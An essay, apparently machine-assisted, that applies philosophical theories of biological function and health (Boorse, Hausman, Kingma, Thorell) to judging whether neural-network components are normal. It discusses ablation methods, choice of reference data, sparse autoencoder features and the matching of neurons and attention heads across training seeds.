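*Teleological Functions* defends an account that, like Boorse's, ties functions to goals, partly because such an account covers artifacts as well as organisms. An artifact may still have more than one goal. Even for organisms, Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Functions*, count development and helping as goals alongside survival and reproduction. Goals can also conflict. Hausman describes the female octopus, which starves while tending her eggs unless someone removes her optic nerves. The nerves serve her reproduction at the expense of her survival, so whether removing them is a loss depends on which goal we judge it by.

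One replacement for survival and reproduction is low loss on the training objective. Its advantages are that training pushes the weights towards low loss and that every network with the same training recipe shares the objective. The alternative is success at the task for which people deploy the network, such as answering patients' questions.

A component's function can depend on which of these goals we choose. For example, a head that helps predict the menus and copyright notices on web pages has a function if the goal is to lower a general language model's training loss, but it may contribute nothing to a medical assistant. Conversely, a feature that makes an assistant refuse to help build a weapon may not help predict web text. A network without that feature lacks an important part if the goal is safe assistance, but not if the goal is low loss on web text.

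The goal also affects how researchers divide a network into parts. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes explanation as starting from a behaviour and looking for the parts responsible. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a network has a single correct division and think the useful one depends on the researchers' goal, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception. Single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, so they may be poor equivalents of organs.

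The choice of task seems to matter more for small parts than for large ones. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied five language models on six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. For each task, they identified the parts that mattered most and removed them. When the parts were attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, removing one task's set harmed another task nearly as much as removing that task's own set, with a difference of 0.7 percentage points of accuracy under one method of finding the parts and 5.4 under another. When the parts were single neurons, removing a task's own set did far more damage than removing another task's set. A change of task may therefore take away a neuron's function entirely but leave a large block's function intact.

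Even with the task fixed, whether a component is useful or harmful may depend on how the task is scored. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition (2025)* reports that removing certain neurons improved a model's preference for the right answer, measured by the gap between answer scores, but reduced the share of sums it got right. The paper suggests this happens because removing them greatly strengthens the right answer on some sums and does nothing for others.

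### Measuring a contribution

Thorell objects that Boorse provides no unit of efficiency and no way to weigh survival against reproduction. Thorell proposes measuring a part's efficiency by its effect on remaining life expectancy. We imagine putting the patient's part into a standard member of the reference class, then divide that organism's new life expectancy by its old one. If a standard sixty-year-old has 20 years left, but would have 0.2 with the bone marrow of a patient with untreated leukaemia, the marrow's efficiency is 0.2 / 20 = 0.01.

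Networks come with a unit, because the loss is already a number, and ablation gives a component's contribution in that unit:

contribution = loss without the component − loss with it

Unlike Thorell's test, this leaves the component in its own network. Moving it into a standard network would be difficult because networks trained from different seeds may not represent information in the same way.

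The formula does not specify what the loss compares. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the ablated network's predictions with those of the intact network. With the usual loss functions, no component can then have a negative contribution, because no ablated network can match the intact network better than it matches itself. Even a component that reliably causes mistakes would seem useful, since removing it changes the predictions. Boorse asks whether a part serves a goal, and answering that requires comparing predictions with correct answers, which Li and Janson mention as a common alternative.

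The measured effect of removing a component also depends on the value that replaces its output. Li and Janson distinguish the damage done by deleting a component's information from the damage done by inserting a value that misleads the rest of the network. To minimize the second kind, they search for the constant that raises the loss least. They tested this on GPT-2-small, an early language model, using sentences where the task was to identify which of two people received something. For the median component, this constant raised the loss 11.1 percent as much as substituting zero did, and 33.0 percent as much as substituting the component's average output. Anyone who measures one network with zeros and the rest of the class with averages could easily mistake the difference in method for a defect in that network.

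### The parts of a complete claim

Hausman's definition of efficiency already refers to a system, a reference class and a goal, and assumes a relevant environment. A claim that a network component is abnormal needs similar detail:

1. **The quantity measured**, such as the rise in loss when the average output replaces the component's own.
2. **The inputs** on which the experimenter measures it.
3. **The class of networks** that supplies the comparison.
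4. **The rule for finding counterparts** in those networks.
5. **The cut-off**, including whether it applies to low values only or to high ones too.
6. **The goal** to which the component contributes.

Comparing components across networks requires a rule for deciding which ones are counterparts. Ordinary medicine has no equivalent, because a doctor can identify even a failing heart by its position and connections. Trott lists five ways in which components of different networks might correspond, including position and the point in training at which they appear, but treats a shared function as the minimum. That requirement is sensible for studying whether a mechanism recurs but awkward for finding faults, because a component that has stopped performing its function would no longer count as a counterpart of those that still perform it.

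With all six items specified, "this head is abnormal" might become a claim that another researcher could check: "On English news text, replacing this head's output with its average raises the next-token loss, but the rise is at least two standard deviations below the class average. The class is the heads that best match its attention pattern in twenty networks trained from other seeds, and the goal is accurate prediction."

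### One component with three standard scores

To express how far a component is from the average of its class, we can use the standard score, which has the same form as the T-score for bone density:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

Here x is the component's contribution, and the mean and standard deviation come from its counterparts. In the following invented example, a component contributes 0.020 to a network. We compare it with three classes, keeping the inputs, goal and ablation method the same, and use a cut-off of two standard deviations.

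| Class | Mean | Standard deviation | z | Low values only | Low and high values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other seeds | 0.050 | 0.010 | −3.0 | abnormal | abnormal |
| Sibling models | 0.022 | 0.004 | −0.5 | normal | normal |
| Another model family | 0.010 | 0.005 | +2.0 | normal | abnormal |

The component is the same in every row. If contributions followed a bell curve, about one in 740 counterparts from other seeds would score as low as this one, compared with nearly one in three among the siblings. Both results could be correct. For example, the parent checkpoint may have had a weak version of the component, which all the siblings inherited.

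For Boorse, a score of +2.0 is healthy, because he sets no upper limit on efficiency. An anomaly detector that tests for unusual values in both directions would flag it. Boorse considers a similar test for organisms, which would define disease as a departure from typical structure instead of typical function. He rejects it because unusual structure accompanies superior functioning as often as inferior functioning, so the test would count some superior organs as diseased.

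A two-sided test makes more sense for activations because, like hormone levels, they can be too high or too low for the rest of the system.

High contributions are also worth looking at because they may reflect a lack of reserve capacity. Removing a person's only kidney would be fatal without treatment, but that doesn't make it a better kidney. Similarly, a component with a score of +2.0 may be doing ordinary work in a network that has no backup for it. An engineer would want to know about that weakness in the network.

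## Training inputs and other data as the standard of comparison

Comparing a component with its counterparts requires other networks, so keeping one network and changing the text it reads takes fewer resources. If inputs correspond to Boorse's typical occasions, changing the text shows how much a judgment of normality depends on which occasions we count as typical.

### One neuron and four collections of text

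An early demonstration used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested whether its individual neurons respond to recognizable concepts. Following a common method, they ran many sentences through the network, listed the ten that activated a neuron most strongly, and looked for something those ten shared.

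The 624,712 sentences came from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. BERT's last layer represents each sentence as 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as the activation of one neuron.

The sentences that most activated neuron 221 differed across three datasets, even though the network was the same. In the Quora questions, they were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so the neuron seemed to respond to songs. In the question-answering passages, they opened with dates and reported events, such as talks about a new football stadium. In the novels, they described people taking things out of briefcases and pockets.

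Many other neurons behaved like this. For 25 randomly chosen neurons, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. They also examined the top sentences for 33 random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of the 768 numbers, and 29 sets of ten random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for neurons, 82 percent for random directions and 14 percent for random sentences. An arbitrary direction is about as likely as a neuron to produce a pattern in its top ten sentences, so such a pattern is weak evidence that a neuron has a particular function.

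*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the study gives no confidence intervals. A standard calculation gives 95 percent intervals of about 61 to 91 percent for neurons and about 5 to 31 percent for random sentences. The samples are small, but the gap is too large to be sampling error.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. The first is that each collection covers a narrow slice of English and occupies its own region of BERT's 768-dimensional space. A simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's collection from its position in that space. Sorting by one neuron therefore picks out different kinds of sentence in each collection. The second reason is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences at the edge of a region tend to share a theme whichever direction we sort them in. The third is that people see patterns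 too readily. One annotator found 1.6 patterns per direction, and another found 0.56.

The researchers also checked whether a few odd sentences caused the illusion. The 1 percent of Quora questions furthest from the rest filled 48 percent of the top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted when they left these questions out.

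Some regularities did hold in all four collections. The researchers split each collection into fifths by a neuron's activation and counted how often a given word appeared in each fifth. Within a single collection, the count rose or fell steadily across the fifths for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs. Only 1.9 percent of pairs showed this pattern in all four collections, but that is still far more than chance would produce if the collections were independent.

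The study was about what neurons mean, but one of its results also bears on which activations count as abnormal. For each neuron, the researchers compared the range of the top ten activations in one collection with the range in another, and the ranges overlapped in 38 percent of cases. In the other 62 percent, all ten values from one collection were higher than every activation in the other. If we had used the lower collection as the baseline, we would have called those ten activations unprecedented, although they came from ordinary questions, articles or novels.

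The choice of text can also mislead us about what a neuron does. An engineer who had tested neuron 221 only on Quora might have recorded that it detects questions about songs. Because of this incorrect record, the neuron's strong response to dates would have looked like a fault.

### Features and firing rates in later work

Researchers now tend to study learned features more than single neurons. They often find these features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to express a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A feature "fires" on an input if the SAE uses it there. The SAE's training text affects which features it finds, so the data help determine which components researchers can assess for normality.

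*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* examines the features behind a small chat model's refusals of harmful requests. Earlier work had found a single direction in such a model's activations that governs refusal. An SAE trained on web text could not rebuild this direction from a few interpretable features, but one trained on chat data did better and found features that were more useful for controlling refusals. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained only on medical text reconstructed a model's activations in that field more accurately than SAEs trained on broad data. Even on identical data, two training runs of an SAE can find different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* describes a large SAE for which only 30 percent of features were shared across random seeds.

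A feature found in one dataset may not play the same role in another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tested this with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features for whether a question is answerable, using several datasets, some built for the study. Probes, simple classifiers trained directly on the model's activations, outperformed the SAE features. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained SAEs on one medical collection and tested the features and their descriptions on five others. A test like this would have revealed the flaw in the song theory of neuron 221.

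*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) recommends testing on several datasets as part of a minimum standard for claims that a few neurons are responsible for a behaviour. A small set of neurons could predict hallucinations, in which a model states falsehoods as fact, across models and datasets. However, the choice of neurons was not unique, and other sets might have worked as well. Accurate prediction on new data therefore does not show that a particular neuron's function is to detect hallucinations.

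A feature's firing rate, the share of inputs on which it fires, also depends on the text. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared the features of a new kind of SAE with those of a conventional one. Features with no close equivalent in the conventional SAE had a median firing rate of 0.8 to 1.0 percent, while those with a close equivalent had a median of 2.5 percent or more. These rates are averages over whatever text the researchers used. If an SAE always uses 64 of its 4,096 features on each input, the average rate across features is 1.6 percent on any text. A change of subject can therefore make some features fire more often only if others fire less often.

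Most features are probably rare. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), an artificial dataset for testing SAEs, assumes by default that firing rates follow a power law, because concept frequencies in natural data do. Under the simplest such law, the hundredth most common feature fires one hundredth as often as the most common.

Pruning a network means deleting some of its weights to make it smaller. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) sorted features into fifths by firing rate and found that the rarest survived pruning best. In 11 of 17 experiments, the survival rate fell with every step from the rarest fifth to the most frequent. So before calling the loss of a feature unusual, we should compare that feature with others that fire about as often.

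Which features fire about equally often depends on the text used to measure them. A feature for heart disease might be in the rarest fifth on general text and the most frequent fifth on medical text. One suspected reason that frequent features are fragile is that they are generic and share weights with many others. If so, measuring frequency on medical text would group the heart-disease feature with the frequent ones without making it any more fragile, so comparing it with them would be misleading.

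### A feature that is rare overall and common in cardiology

A small invented example shows how far apart two baselines can be. Suppose cardiology makes up 0.1 percent of a network's training text. A feature fires on 20 percent of cardiology passages and on 0.01 percent of all other passages. Its overall firing rate is

0.001 × 0.20 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0003

or about 3 passages in 10,000. A hospital now runs 1,000 cardiology passages through the network. The table compares two possible results with two baselines, using the standard score and treating the passages as independent.

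| Baseline | Expected firings | Standard deviation | z if it fires 200 times | z if it never fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All training text | 0.3 | 0.55 | +365 | −0.5 |
| Cardiology text | 200 | 12.6 | 0 | −15.8 |

Compared with all training text, 200 firings are extremely anomalous and complete silence is normal, but the reverse is true compared with cardiology text. Real passages from the same document resemble one another, so the true standard deviations would be larger, but not by enough to remove this difference.

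For the hospital, the cardiology baseline is clearly better, since the general one would flag a working feature as abnormal and miss a broken one. Mixed traffic is harder to judge. If 5 percent of a service's passages are about cardiology, we should expect about ten firings in 1,000 passages, which is 18 standard deviations above the general baseline entirely because of the mix of subjects. An engineer can correct for this by weighting each subject's expected rate by its share of the traffic, much as epidemiologists adjust death rates for age.

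This correction requires a list of subjects, and the arithmetic doesn't determine how fine the list should be. Cardiology could be split into heart failure and heart rhythm, and each of those could be split again, until each class contains a single passage. A fixed network normally gives the same activations every time it reads the same passage, so every component would then be perfectly typical of its class. We could also define a class as "passages on which this feature fires", which would make firing normal by definition. This is like comparing heavy drinkers' livers only with one another. A list of subjects avoids this problem if it is drawn up without looking at what the feature does.

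### From training text to deployment traffic

"The data" can mean several bodies of text. The full training mixture is everything the network learned from, so it arguably best represents the conditions that shaped the network's components. But it is usually too large to run through the network again, and outsiders often cannot get it. The network may also have memorized parts of it. A component that helps recite a memorized passage lowers the loss on the training text but may contribute nothing on new text.

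Researchers therefore often use a held-out sample, which is text of the same kind that they kept out of training. This avoids memorization but is unreliable for rare features. The cardiology feature would fire three times on average in 10,000 random passages, with a 5 percent chance of not firing at all. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* counts a feature as "alive" if it fires on at least one held-out token, so a feature could count as dead in one sample and alive in a larger one.

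Fine-tuning data are narrower than pretraining data. A feature for symptoms may be rare in a general model's pretraining data but common in the patients' questions used to fine-tune it. The refusal study suggests that fine-tuning data are the better guide to behaviour the network learned from them, such as refusing requests. But they are a poor standard for features that serve general skills, because those features may rarely be active on such narrow text.

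Deployment traffic, the inputs users send, is the most relevant baseline for anyone who depends on the network. It is also the least stable, because users and their interests change. It can also make a fault look normal. If a refusal feature stops activating and engineers keep updating the baseline with recent traffic, the feature's inactivity will soon be typical of that baseline.

Hausman deals with a similar problem in medicine by judging health against "benchmark" environments, which must be widespread, long-lasting, stable and relevant to the part. Without this requirement, he says, it would be healthy to have scurvy wherever food contains no vitamin C. Deployment traffic may not be stable, and the training mixture, though fixed, may have little to do with the network's current work. A reasonable compromise is to take a sample of traffic from a period when the network was working well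 and keep it as the standard. If the goal is low training loss rather than success at a task, a large held-out sample is more suitable.

### The data behind a replacement value

Ablation also depends on data, because the experimenter has to choose the test inputs and often needs further inputs to calculate the value that replaces the component's output.

The simplest replacement for a component's output is zero, which requires no data. But as Li and Subramani point out, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. Mean ablation, a common alternative, uses the component's average output over a reference set of inputs. Li and Subramani repeated their main experiments with mean ablation, averaging over altered versions of the test inputs. Resample ablation instead uses the component's output on another input, typically a copy of the test sentence with the key information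 changed.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference for attention heads by splitting a head's output into two parts:

output on input x = average over the reference set + deviation on x

Zero ablation removes both the head's average output and its deviation from that average. Mean ablation removes only the deviation, so the choice of reference set determines how much of the head's output remains. The model can still work where the average output is enough, and the test measures only what the head contributes by varying its output.

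Suppose a neuron outputs 3 on half of all medical passages, 5 on the other half, and 0 on everything else. Medical text makes up 2 percent of the training mixture. For simplicity, suppose also that the loss on a medical passage rises by 0.01 for each unit of difference between the replacement and the true output.

| Replacement value | Average difference on medical text | Measured contribution |
|---|---|---|
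| Zero | 4 | 0.040 |
| Mean over the training mixture (0.08) | 3.92 | 0.039 |
| Mean over medical text (4) | 1 | 0.010 |

The last two rows both use mean ablation on the same test, but the measured contribution is about four times as large in one as in the other. If counterparts in other networks average 0.039 with a standard deviation of 0.010, measured with means from the training mixture, a colleague who took this neuron's mean from medical text would give it a standard score of −2.9 and might report a defect. Anyone reporting mean ablation therefore has to name the reference set.

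Both measurements are valid. The mean over the training mixture tests whether the neuron contributes anything to the processing of medical text, including a steady signal that the text is medical. The mean over medical text tests whether the neuron helps to distinguish one medical passage from another. Boorse's definition covers the part's whole contribution to the goal, which favours the first test. The drawback of that test, which Li and Janson identified, is that a value typical of general text may distort the rest of the network's processing of a medical passage.

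Mean ablation can also be too weak to separate important heads from unimportant ones. In a pilot test on a small reasoning model and competition mathematics problems, *Thinking Sparks!* found that mean ablation often barely distinguished between matched groups of five heads. The paper therefore relies on zero ablation, but it interprets a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads when nothing replaces them.

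Researchers who study image classifiers also have to choose a replacement for what they remove. Many methods are meant to identify the pixels that matter most to a classifier, and one way to test such a method is to replace those pixels and measure how far the classifier's confidence falls. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) tested more than 15 methods on over 2,000 images, replacing pixels with noise, zeros, averages or shuffled pieces of the image. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the replacement. Rankings of components by ablation may be similarly sensitive to the replacement, though the paper did not test them.

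### Kingma and Hausman on similar circumstances

Philosophers have argued about a version of this choice for organisms. Kingma argued in 2010 that Boorse's theory cannot take circumstances into account without classifying many diseases as normal. Kingma's example is the stomach, which stops digesting both during hard exercise and after a paralysing poison. Thorell illustrates the difficulty with three typical responses: liver failure after an overdose of paracetamol, scurvy after a lack of vitamin C, and fractures after violence. All three count as normal if we compare people only with others in similar circumstances, but if we ignore circumstances, the idle stomach of someone who has fasted counts as diseased.

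*Health and environment from adaptation to adaptivity* extends the argument from overdoses to malaria. Boorse might reply that overdoses are not typical occasions for a human liver. Malaria is plainly a disease too, but it is hard to exclude as untypical because it has been part of the human environment for long enough to shape human evolution.

Hausman answers that we should ask what an organ is still able to do. His answer depends on distinguishing whether it is normal for a liver to lose its capacities after an overdose from whether a liver without those capacities is normal. He thinks only the second question matters for health, and that we should answer it by comparing the liver's capacities with those of the whole reference class. This comparison counts the idle stomach as normal but not the poisoned liver. Thorell says that Boorse has answered Kingma in the same way, as have Garson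 and Piccinini.

Kingma replied in 2016 with the example of pregnancy. Compared with women in general, a pregnant woman is less able to run, lift or bend, and her immune system is partly suppressed. Hausman's rule seems to make these changes pathological, but medicine treats them as normal. Comparing her only with other pregnant women would give the right result, but that means going back to comparing individuals in similar circumstances, and by that standard the poisoned liver counts as normal too.

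Thorell thinks this reply mistakes a circumstance for a capacity. A woman who isn't pregnant would have the same difficulties if she were, so she and a pregnant woman have the same capacities in different situations. On this view, a situation includes facts inside the body, such as hormone levels and the presence of a foetus. Thorell argues that any theory has to allow this because, for example, the stomach's release of acid depends on a hormone that other cells release when food arrives.

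This answers the pregnancy example but makes poison more difficult. If a hormone in the blood is part of the situation, a drug in the blood should be too, and any healthy liver would fail given enough paracetamol. Thorell can still say that the overdose has damaged the liver, because the liver would keep working badly after the drug was gone. A poison that paralyses the stomach only while it is present is harder to classify, since a healthy stomach in that situation would also stop.

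The line is easier to draw in a trained network, where a component's capacities change only if the weights do. Pruning deletes weights, so it is equivalent to an overdose. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* found that frequent features often disappear when engineers prune a network. A network that has lost such a feature is normal compared only with other pruned networks, but it lacks a capacity that its counterparts have when compared with the whole class, including unpruned networks. Hausman's rule gives the more useful answer here, because an engineer who prunes a network wants to know what it has lost.

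### Components that are silent on most inputs

The two rules also lead to different tests for a component that is rarely active. If we compare components under similar circumstances, we can check a log of ordinary use to see whether the component was active on the kinds of text that usually activate its counterparts. A feature that is inactive on 99.97 percent of passages passes if its counterparts are inactive on the same passages. But we can't use the log to judge the component on kinds of text that the log doesn't contain. For example, if nobody has asked about cardiology, a broken cardiology feature and a working one have identical records.

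Under Hausman's rule, a component is judged by what it could do. He describes the immune system as "always on call" even when it has no work, and its activity in a healthy week would be a poor basis for judging it. In the debate about brain function, *Context and Neural Function* similarly distinguishes performing a function from being competent to perform it, and suggests that a brain region might keep several competences while using only one of them, or none, in a given context.

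Testing a capacity requires inputs that should trigger it, and a small set of these is far more informative than a large set of general text. In the cardiology example, a working feature has a 97 percent chance of staying inactive on 100 random passages, so its inactivity there is almost no evidence of a fault. On 100 cardiology passages, that chance falls to about 2 in 10 billion.

It is hard to know what subject the test text should cover when a component has never been seen to fire. One approach is to work backwards from the component's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) examined a feature that others had judged to be dead. An automatic description, based on the words the feature would make more likely if it fired, suggested video games and their players. The researchers used this description to find text that activated the feature.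 It had been able to fire all along, but the earlier tests had not included a suitable input.

A single success shows that a feature can fire, but not that it fires when it should. Garson and Piccinini define dysfunction as the inability to perform a function at an appropriate rate in appropriate situations. By that definition, a cardiology feature that fires on one in a thousand passages about the heart is still defective if its counterparts fire on one in five.

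## Finding the same component in networks trained from other seeds

We can't call a cardiology feature defective for firing less often than its counterparts unless we know which features in other networks are its counterparts. We can identify a heart by its position and connections, but we can't match features that way across networks trained from different seeds, because the networks don't share a comparable arrangement of features.

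### Reordering a layer

Suppose two neurons output 3 and 1, and the next step of the calculation multiplies them by 2 and 5 and adds the results, which gives 11. If we swap the neurons and also swap the weights that multiply them, the next step adds 5 × 1 and 2 × 3, which is still 11. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule for a network with one layer of hidden neurons:

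W₂ f(W₁x) = (W₂Pᵀ) f(PW₁x)

W₁ holds the weights coming into the neurons, W₂ holds the weights going out, and P is a permutation matrix that reorders the neurons. Since f acts on each neuron separately, reordering the neurons before f gives the same result as reordering them after it. Pᵀ then restores the original order, so both sides compute the same function.

Training doesn't favour any particular order of neurons within a layer. Their starting weights normally come from the same random distribution, and the training procedure treats the neurons alike. If neuron 12 performs some function in one run, any neuron in that layer is equally likely to perform it in the next. GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons in each layer, so even if every neuron had an exact counterpart in the same layer of another run, the chance of finding it at the same position would be 1 in 4,096.

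If f replaces negative sums with zero, reordering neurons isn't the only change that preserves what the network computes. We can also double a neuron's incoming weights and constant and halve its outgoing weights. The neuron's activations are then twice as large, but removing it does the same damage as before. So a difference in contribution between two networks is still informative, even though a difference in activation may come only from this rescaling.

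Attention heads have no fixed order either, because the network adds up their outputs. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) points out that we can also split a head into two copies with the same attention pattern, one supplying 30 percent of the original output and the other 70 percent. A network with room for the extra head would compute exactly what it did before. Each copy would typically contribute less than the original head, though, so someone who compared heads one by one might report two weak heads in a network that works as well as before.

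Bürgin and colleagues analyse one way to give neurons fixed identities, which is to set some of each neuron's incoming weights to random values that stay the same in every run. Some functions then require smaller weights in one neuron than in another. Because training tends to produce small weights, the same neuron may learn the same function each time. This can still fail when inputs are redundant. A neuron that receives no input from one pixel of an image may be able to compute its value from the surrounding pixels, and so perform the same function as a neuron connected to that pixel. Ordinary language models do not have such fixed weights, so researchers have to find counterparts after training.

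### Matching neurons by their activations

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) studied five GPT-2 medium models that differed only in their seeds. They compared one model's neurons with those of the other four to look for counterparts.

1. They ran all five models on the same 100 million tokens and recorded the activations.
2. For each neuron in the starting model, they calculated the correlation between its activations and those of every neuron in another model, and kept the highest. A correlation of 1 means that two neurons rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. They did this for each of the four other models.
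3. They repeated the search after replacing the neurons of each layer with random weighted mixtures of those neurons.
4. They subtracted the best correlation with a mixture from the best correlation with a real neuron, and averaged the result over the four models. They call this the excess correlation.
5. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5.

The mixtures provide a baseline, which is needed because the best of 98,304 candidates may correlate fairly well by luck. Two layers may also hold similar information without dividing it among their neurons in the same way, and random mixtures would then match about as well as real neurons do. If a neuron's best correlations in the four models were 0.82, 0.78, 0.75 and 0.73, their mean would be 0.77. Subtracting a baseline of 0.20 would give an excess correlation of 0.57, and the neuron would count as universal.

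In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3 percent. The share was similar in Pythia-160M but higher in GPT-2 small, at 4.16 percent. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M is much closer in size to GPT-2 small than to GPT-2 medium.

The choice among the four comparison models mattered little. On average, a neuron's best correlation was only 0.049 higher in the most favourable model than in the least favourable one. Counterparts also tended to lie at similar depths in their networks, so a neuron's layer, unlike its position within that layer, gives some indication of its function.

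The threshold matters more, and Gurnee and colleagues say there is no principled way to set it. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied a similar test to five GPT-2 small models with three thresholds. In the latest checkpoints they examined, 11.3 percent of neurons passed at 0.4, 5.7 percent at 0.5 and 2.4 percent at 0.6. Whether a neuron has a counterpart therefore depends partly on convention, like Boorse's lower limit of normal.

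### Unusual in the layer and typical across seeds

Many of the universal neurons have functions that are easy to describe. Some respond to a single word, and others to tokens that begin with a certain letter. The researchers found neurons of this second kind for 18 of the 26 letters. Other neurons respond to places in Canada or Japan, or to the token after a comma.

Universal neurons are also unusual compared with the rest of their layer. Gurnee and colleagues measured the skew and kurtosis of the sums that each neuron calculates before it applies the function f. Skew measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis is high when extreme values are common. A bell curve has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3, and the neurons that failed the test usually had values close to these. Universal neurons had much higher skew and kurtosis because their sums were usually negative but occasionally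 very large.

The two reference classes therefore give nearly opposite results:

| Neuron | Compared with its layer | Compared with other seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | unusual | has close counterparts |
| Not universal | ordinary | has no close counterpart |

An anomaly detector that compared neurons only within their layer would tend to flag the neurons that recur most consistently across the five networks, and would treat most neurons found in only one network as normal.

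A likely reason is that most neurons respond to many unrelated things. A sum of many small, unrelated influences tends to follow a bell curve whatever the influences are, so these neurons have similar distributions even though each run mixes the influences differently. A neuron that responds to one rare thing has a lopsided distribution, and that thing is the same in every run.

None of this makes universal neurons defective, because skew and kurtosis describe a neuron's activity, not its contribution. Universal neurons typically have large weights, which suggests that they are useful, because training penalized large weights. Nandan and colleagues tested their usefulness more directly by setting the outputs of all the universal neurons to zero, which changed the model's predictions substantially. They report that removing all the other neurons changed little. That is hard to believe, because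 the other neurons make up roughly 95 percent of the network. The comparison group may have been much smaller, since their description of the method calls it only "control" neurons.

### Neurons without a counterpart

About 99 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 medium have no counterpart in networks trained from other seeds, so if lacking one were a defect, almost all of them would be defective. Lacking a counterpart is statistically normal, but this doesn't show that any particular neuron works well. Boorse's theory can't be used to judge a neuron that no other network in the class has, because there is no typical contribution for it to fall short of.

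The small blood vessels of the retina are a similar case. They branch differently from person to person, so a doctor doesn't look for the counterpart of a particular vessel in another patient's eye. The doctor can still judge whether the retina as a whole gets enough blood.

Every neuron can still be given a partner. One of the methods that Theus and colleagues use pairs neurons with similar incoming and outgoing weights to maximize the total similarity of the two networks. They reordered neurons and attention heads, rotated the vectors that pass between layers, and then mixed the weights of two independently trained models. The mixed models had little or no extra loss, for both GPT-2 and image models, which is good evidence that the networks correspond as wholes. But results improved when one neuron could correspond to several. The pairing also gives every neuron a partner even if no good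 one exists, which may be worse than leaving it unpaired when the aim is to judge a single neuron.

A component can also lack a counterpart in another network even though both networks carry the same information. Suppose two small networks each use two neurons to track whether a text is about French, medicine or law. In one network, French activates the first neuron, medicine activates the second, and law activates both. In the other, law activates the first, French activates the second, and medicine activates both. The first network has a neuron for French and law that matches nothing in the second. But if each text is about only one of these subjects, the two activations in either network are enough to identify the subject.

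Researchers call this packing of many features into fewer neurons superposition. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much it lowers the standard scores for the similarity of two layers. If both layers contain the same features but mix them in unrelated random ways, the expected score is roughly the number of neurons divided by the number of features, provided that features greatly outnumber neurons. With 1,000 features and 100 neurons, the score is only about 0.1. In simulations, two layers that shared only some of their features could score higher than two layers with identical features packed more tightly. Networks trained on the same data probably don't mix their features in entirely unrelated ways, so the effect in real networks may be smaller.

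### Identifying a part before judging it

When a neuron does have counterparts, the method of finding them affects whether it is judged normal. Gurnee's method is better for detecting faults because it matches neurons by when they activate and ignores their effects on the rest of the network. If training had left a neuron with outgoing weights that were far too small, its activations would still match those of its counterparts, and ablating it would reveal that it contributed too little. Pairing neurons by all their weights could miss this fault, because the small outgoing weights would make the match worse.

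Correlation also ignores overall scale, so we can still match a neuron to its counterparts when its activations are half as strong as usual. We can't match a neuron with badly damaged incoming weights this way, because it activates on the wrong inputs. To find this kind of fault, we can start from the other networks. If four networks have closely matching neurons for words that begin with Q and the fifth has none, we can check how the fifth handles those words. It may have lost an ability, or it may use several neurons instead.

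A strict threshold can also make the class look more uniform than it is, because it keeps only the closest matches. Suppose the counterparts' mean contribution is 0.050 and the neuron we are judging contributes 0.030. If the standard deviation among all plausible counterparts is 0.010, the neuron's standard score is −2.0. If a strict threshold leaves a group with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.004, the score becomes −5.0, although nothing about the neuron has changed.

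Near-duplicates complicate the comparison too. Gurnee and colleagues found many groups of universal neurons that seemed to have the same function within one network, including 105 that responded to the marker at the beginning of a text. Few were exact copies, and the neurons in a group may work as an ensemble whose errors partly cancel. If a function is spread across five neurons in one network and two in another, comparing single neurons will make those in the first network look weak. It is better to compare each group's total contribution.

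### Attention heads in repeated training runs

Attention heads are easier to compare across seeds than neurons, because a head's attention pattern is defined over the tokens of the text, which are the same for every network. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small language models in 26 configurations, using 50 seeds for most of them. For each head, they searched the same layer of each of the other runs for the head with the most similar attention patterns over a set of prompts. They defined the head's stability as the average of these highest similarities.

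In one eight-layer model, the average stability of heads across seeds was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. This dip in the middle layers was common in the deeper models. The middle layers also had the most distinctive heads, meaning those least like the other heads in their layer. Unusual neurons tend to recur across seeds, but heads recur least in the layers with the most unusual heads.

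Part of this contrast may come from the method. If all the heads in a layer behave alike, each can be matched well with many heads in another run, while a distinctive head can be matched well only with the one that does the same thing. Gurnee's baseline corrects for some chance matches, but the stability score for heads does not.

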